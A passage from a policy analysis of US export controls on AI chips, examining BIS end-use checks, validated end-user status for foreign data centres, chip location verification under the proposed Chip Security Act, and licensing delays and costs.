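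BIS officers make few end-use checks. In the 2024 fiscal year they made just over 1,400 in 60 countries, covering all kinds of goods, according to the findings of a House bill on congress.wiki. BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG 2026) reported that post-shipment checks covered less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong.

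The same bill's sponsors counted only 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025, according to congress.wiki. If the number was similar in 2024, each officer made about 127 checks a year, often in several countries. Dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). BIS's 2026 budget request would have allowed 30 officers, and its 2027 request would raise the number from 25 to over 65, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The figure of 25 may include posts that BIS had funded but not yet filled.

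Validation might make better use of the few inspectors available. If BIS approved all ten of the operators it expected to apply for data-centre status, and each had three sites, inspecting every site twice a year would take 60 visits, about 4% of the number of checks BIS made in 2024. A proper inspection of a large data centre would take much longer than a typical end-use check, and the inspectors would need to know how to query a server. Even so, visiting 30 known sites is easier than monitoring every distributor in Southeast Asia.

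Foreign governments can limit what inspectors do, as China's did in the programme's first years. Singapore's cooperation over Megaspeed suggests that access is easier elsewhere. But a government that has put public money into a data centre may not want American officials to arrive unannounced, and a week's warning gives a dishonest operator time to prepare for the inspection.

### Checking where chips are

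Location verification could cover the time between visits. The version that has attracted the most attention uses the kind of timing test BIS suggested to data-centre operators, with a trusted "landmark" server. Secure software or firmware on the chip would let the server identify which chip had replied.

A chip in Johor could reply to a landmark server in nearby Singapore within a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that didn't reply could be broken, offline or in a smuggler's warehouse, so BIS would need a rule for how long a chip could go without replying before someone had to check on it in person.

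This check would have made it harder to pass off dummy servers as real ones, because a copy with no working chip cannot respond. It would also help an inspector who has time to visit only one of an operator's three sites, by showing which has the most chips that fail to respond. It would not identify a tenant who rents the chips from abroad or show who owns the operator, so it works better as an addition to validation than as a replacement.

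The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted several methods besides signals from the chip: regular audits or inventories at the approved destination, or certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controlled its chips. An operator that already filed inventories as a validated end user might have been able to rely partly on those. But an inventory or a certificate would again require trusting the company's own account, which a signal is meant to reduce.

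The industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the technology is ready, and the industry itself may be divided. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. It already offers customers a tool for monitoring chips across data centres, which could indicate what country the chips are in. Basic location checks therefore look feasible, but a tool for willing customers does not have to withstand attempts to falsify a chip's location.

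Nvidia has also objected to back doors and kill switches. Supporters reply in *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, that the bill forbids them. But the clause they quote only prevents the bill from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, which is not quite a ban on them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the New York charges, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. By 8 December it was in the House text of the annual defence bill, alongside the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, another proposal to restrict chip exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, but they were not yet law as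 of 9 December.

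## What regulators see and what it costs

The argument for validated status has four premises:

1. Officials have too little time, and exporters wait too long for licences.
2. A few large operators buy most of the chips, so vetting those operators covers most of the trade.
3. Officials can vet such operators reliably, and the operators have too much to lose to cheat.
4. Reports and site reviews make up for the loss of a government decision on each shipment.

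If all four are true, BIS can speed up deliveries to large operators without losing track of the chips. There is good evidence for the long waits but much weaker evidence for the rest.

### Long queues and their causes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days, compared with 38 days in the 2023 fiscal year. In its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS called this expeditious because the law allows 90 days and a government shutdown had slowed reviews for 43 days. In a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren used the same figure as evidence that BIS had nearly ground to a halt. Her comparison with 2023 leaves out 2024, when the average was already 60 days, so most of the slowdown came before the current leadership took over.

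Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 American technology exporters in early 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56% said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. The survey went out through industry associations, two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and most sold to China, so they probably had harder cases than the average applicant. But BIS's average is also flawed, because it leaves out applications that are still pending, however long they have waited.

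The Semiconductor Industry Association found that licences for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom were also slow, taking 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Staffing explains part of this. In June 2025 GAO reported that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the applications it processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. That is roughly 114 applications per post at the start and 174 at the end, although many of these employees also do other work. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. Warren added that the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff, but that figure covers the whole department, not just BIS.

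However, some of the delay has little to do with workload. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to wait at the last stage for guidance from BIS's leaders. Warren cited reports that Under Secretary Kessler was holding up applications to review the documents himself. BIS takes credit for ending what it calls the "rubber-stamping" of licences under Biden. If BIS's leaders are causing the delay, validated status may not avoid it, because Commerce chairs the committee that grants the status, and Commerce can block any approval.

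Licensing delays also have simpler remedies. CSIS recommends letting career staff decide more of the routine cases and publishing processing times, and it thinks BIS could fix most of the problems under existing law. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require BIS to tell applicants why a decision is late and to report quarterly on its processing. These changes would help every exporter, whereas validation helps only exporters that sell to approved customers.

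Validating data centres would not shorten the general queue much. BIS expected the AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licence requirement, to produce 800 more submissions, less than 3% of the applications it handled in 2025. By comparison, it expected about 1,000 more applications a year from removing the Korean-owned chip factories in China from its list. A large order of AI chips surely takes officials longer than a routine application, so validation could save more time than the number of applications alone would indicate. Chip applications should also rise now that suppliers need licences for five more countries, a change that Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* just before it took effect. But validation would mainly benefit the approved operators and their suppliers.

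### How much of the trade a few operators cover

BIS gave no figures for buyers' market shares when it created the Data Center VEU. Its forecast of ten applicants suggests that it expected a concentrated market, as do the licences it later granted in the Gulf. G42 and Humain each received permission to buy the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, which is what 47 smaller buyers combined could have imported in a year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small quantities.

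Validating a large buyer does not guarantee that its suppliers will use the status, as the General VEU's slow start in China showed.

The market has also changed since 2024. Exemptions for American companies in the Emirates and the five added countries let the biggest buyers skip much of the licensing queue without being validated. BIS still has to handle operators from other countries, but ten of those would probably account for a smaller share of the chips than ten of the largest cloud companies.

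The largest buyers are not necessarily the riskiest, so vetting them makes the system safer only if officials spend the time they save on less familiar buyers. Without a long-term staffing plan, it is hard to know whether BIS would do that.

### Whether officials can identify trustworthy companies

Applied Materials has had a validated subsidiary in China since 2007. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS said the penalty was the legal maximum and its second-largest stand-alone penalty ever. The subsidiary was still on the validated list in May.

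BIS could reasonably treat the penalty and the subsidiary's status separately, since the penalty concerned Applied Materials' exports and not anything the subsidiary had received under that status. Even so, by BIS's account, the company broke the rules despite its long experience with export controls and a great deal to lose. A good reputation makes misconduct less likely, but officials should still check.

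A company with much to lose can also be harder to punish. If BIS revoked the validated status of an operator with 100,000 chips, hospitals and banks that rented from it might find it harder to expand their services, and American suppliers would lose a major customer. An operator that expects those consequences to deter BIS has less reason to fear losing its status. BIS could make the threat more credible by suspending deliveries to one site first, which the VEU rules allow.

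Decision-makers can also ignore clear warnings from vetting. In November 2026, *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reported that the department was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. The unanimity rule for validated status offers some protection, since any department with doubts can block an approval.

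### One operator, forty shipments

Suppose an operator in Jeddah buys 1,600 H100s in a year. Four server makers each send it ten shipments of five servers, for a total of forty shipments spread evenly from January to December. The chips total about 25.3 million TPP, which is just small enough to qualify for the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small quantities. The example can therefore be used to compare three routes as BIS designed them in January 2025.

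With individual licences, each server maker applies once, attaching its purchase order for 50 servers. Officials learn who is buying, how much and for what purpose before anything ships, and they can refuse. If a review took the 2025 average of 62 days, a company that applied on 1 January could start shipping in early March. BIS would make four decisions, or forty if the operator placed a separate order for each delivery.

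With validated status, officials examine the operator before the first shipment and make no further decisions unless something goes wrong. The operator reports its inventory and delivery dates by 15 July and 15 January. If it files on 15 July, BIS waits 194 days to learn of a server that arrived on 2 January and 15 days to learn of one that arrived on 30 June. The average delay for operators that file on the deadline is about three and a half months.

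Under the exception, officials make no decision. Each server maker sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a statement from the operator within 30 days of shipping, so BIS may learn of a delivery sooner than it would from a validated operator. But the statement contains little more than the buyer's name, a general description of the goods, and promises about their use and the annual limit. BIS required notice before shipping only for shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 202 H100s, so the shipments of 40 in this example would not have needed it.

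| | Individual licences | Validated status | Small-quantity exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the example | Four | One, before the first shipment | None |
| When BIS learns of a delivery | Planned quantity before shipping | 15 days to six and a half months afterwards | Up to 30 days afterwards |
| Evidence that chips arrived | None from the application | Operator's inventory | None |
| Information about tenants | Only what the application contains | Customer list every six months from National holders | None |
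| Information about site security | Only if officials ask | Application and yearly attestation | None |

Under the same rule, BIS would have learned even less about buyers in partner countries, because a supplier had to send BIS only a single statement, and only for a buyer receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

Officials can check customs filings for shipments leaving the United States, whichever route a supplier uses. Servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Jeddah do not pass through American customs, so the half-yearly reports from the reexporter and the operator would fill a larger gap for those shipments.

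### What officials lose by giving up licences

A licence permits a planned sale but does not prove that it took place. In November 2026 a House committee released records of approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Estimates of how many chips China had received could be wrong by hundreds of thousands if they were based on these approvals.

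The review before a licence is also limited, since officials usually judge documents without visiting the buyer. BIS made only 54 checks on foreign parties before licensing in the 2025 fiscal year, or about one for every 565 applications it processed in calendar 2025.

The reviewing departments do not always have all the documents. Energy Department officials told GAO that they sometimes did not know BIS had written a background report on a foreign company. Officials from other departments had recommended denying an application just to start a formal dispute, which would let them see more of the file. The Defense Department identified seven licences from which BIS had dropped agreed conditions without consulting the other departments. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction.

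Officials could learn more from one careful examination of the Jeddah operator, including a visit, than from four licence applications. But licences have the advantage of expiring, whereas validated status continues until someone ends it. Licences for AI chips generally last a year, so each server maker must come back with a new order, and officials can look at the buyer again.

Suppose a Chinese company buys a stake in the Jeddah operator in June. A validated operator must report this promptly, and BIS can then stop deliveries from all four suppliers with one decision. If the operator hides the investment, officials may not notice until they inspect its records. Under the licences, they would have another chance to find it when the suppliers applied again the following January, although an operator willing to deceive BIS could deceive its suppliers too. Making validated status expire, perhaps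 every two years, would restore some of this protection with little extra burden.

Reports are useful only if officials read them and act on them. Enforcement agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), who would have to pursue many of the discrepancies, already had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Former Commerce Department officials also allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). When officials are slow to act, a licence requirement is safer because chips cannot legally ship until an official approves them, whereas a validated operator keeps receiving chips even if no one has read its report.

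### BIS's estimates of the burden

BIS's official estimates of the paperwork are remarkably low. In October 2024 the Federal Register notice put the time for a submission at 29.4 minutes and the expected number of applications at ten:

**10 × 29.4 minutes = 294 minutes, or 4.9 hours**

That is less than five hours in total for all ten operators to describe their owners, customers, networks, cybersecurity, staff rules and suppliers. The figure is BIS's standard average for a broad group of forms, including ordinary licence applications, so it is almost no help in estimating how much work it takes to become validated.

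The January 2025 estimates by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have the same weakness. BIS allowed 29.6 minutes for an application, 1.5 hours for a submission under a licence exception, three minutes for an electronic export filing and less than a minute for keeping records. If all 800 extra submissions it expected were applications, they would take about 395 hours. BIS put no dollar figure on the paperwork in either rule, and its hours did not cover guarding a building, hiring an assessor or replacing Chinese network equipment.

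### Who bears the cost

With ordinary licences, the supplier does most of the paperwork, and every supplier has to repeat it. Validation moves most of the work to the operator, which prepares one large application and then maintains the security and records that BIS requires. Within the government, four departments have to examine the applicant and someone has to check its reports.

Many of the operator's costs are fixed. It needs a compliance team, a security assessment and legal advice whether it has 1,600 chips or 100,000. Suppose these cost $3 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a server with eight H100s costs $300,000. For the Jeddah operator, with 200 servers, the yearly cost would equal 5% of its $60 million hardware investment. An operator with 100,000 chips would have invested $3.75 billion. Even if it had more sites and spent ten times as much on compliance,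 its yearly cost would equal only 0.8% of that investment.

American cloud companies that sell to federal agencies at the FedRAMP High level would have a further advantage, because they have already paid for much of the required security. A regional operator might have to build it for the first time.

BIS did not analyse this effect in either rule. The Regulatory Flexibility Act normally requires agencies to consider how a rule will affect small businesses, but it did not apply because export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement for advance public comment. If BIS had done the analysis, it might have drawn up something simpler for small operators. The exception for small quantities would have helped the very smallest. Medium-sized operators would have been worst off, because they would have had too many chips for the exception and too few to spread the costs widely.

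Ordinary licensing favours large companies as well. Some exporters told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out what was happening to their applications. Small suppliers can rarely afford that. A published standard and a list that any supplier can use would help them, even if the standard kept small operators off the list.

### What each side wants

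The public had little opportunity to comment formally on the data-centre status. BIS issued the October 2024 version as a final rule without asking for comments first. It invited comments on the January 2025 version, but before the comment period ended it announced that it would rescind the rule. Some of the industry's effort went into related rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), for example, was about due diligence on chip manufacturing. Most of the positions below come from surveys, letters and lobbying, or are inferred from each group's interests.

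Chipmakers and other exporters argue that delay is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because a customer that gives up on American suppliers may turn to Chinese ones. In the US-China Business Council's small survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), 73% of companies said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of licence delays, and 36% had lost at least tens of millions of dollars. The survey covers trade with China, where data-centre status was never available, so it does not show what validation would save. But the argument also applies to Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, because if an operator there buys Chinese chips instead, BIS gets neither an inventory nor a right to inspect.

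A large cloud company has the most to gain from validation, because one approval could cover many suppliers and sites. Its best argument is predictability, since it has to order chips, power and buildings years ahead and can cope with strict conditions more easily than with an unknown wait. The recent exemptions weaken that argument for American companies.

Smaller operators can fairly complain that BIS would be treating size as a sign of trustworthiness. A company with one well-run building and 20 customers may be easier to inspect than a multinational with 50 sites and thousands of tenants. BIS could address this by scaling its requirements to the number of chips, or by letting several small operators share an approved building and its security assessment.

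Host governments worry about control over their own economies. They may accept that Washington should know where the chips are, but object to American officials seeing local companies' customer lists, especially if American competitors in the same city do not have to provide theirs. The current leadership of the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts part of this criticism. The bureau wrote in its annual report that the AI Diffusion Rule would have "suffocated the global AI industry" and alienated partners and allies. A host government could reasonably ask that American and local operators follow the same rules.

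Security-minded critics worry first about trusting the wrong company. Warren objected to G42's licence-free access to chips because of reported concerns about diversion to China, and noted that the decision followed large Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses. She also cited reports that the administration had stopped BIS from adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List. Her letter was not specifically about validated status, but the same concern applies to it. A bad validation lets every supplier ship to the same buyer, while a bad licensing decision affects one exporter's sales.

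Warren's letter also criticized BIS for slow licensing, so the same person can want both speed and security. An agency with enough competent staff could do better on both.

### When validation improves both speed and visibility

The effects of validation depend first on what would happen without it. Where suppliers would otherwise need individual licences, validation can speed up deliveries and give officials more information about where the chips are. Where suppliers need no licence, as with many American operators, validation would still give officials more information but would add paperwork and delay. If officials would otherwise refuse a licence, validating the operator means accepting a risk they would have avoided.

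The best candidate for validation is an operator that buys repeatedly from several suppliers, owns and runs its chips at a few sites, and receives many of them from outside the United States. Validation would spare it several rounds of licensing each year and give BIS an inventory that it could not get from customs data. A company that plans a single purchase is better off applying for a licence, because validation would take months and spare it only one wait.

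An operator whose tenants change every week is a poor candidate for validation if BIS sees a customer list only twice a year. BIS could ask for monthly lists and immediate notice of large new tenants, but that would make the status more expensive. Officials would also have to approve operators reasonably quickly. If an operator waits a year for validation when its suppliers could have obtained licences in two months, it gets its chips later and BIS receives no additional reports in the meantime.
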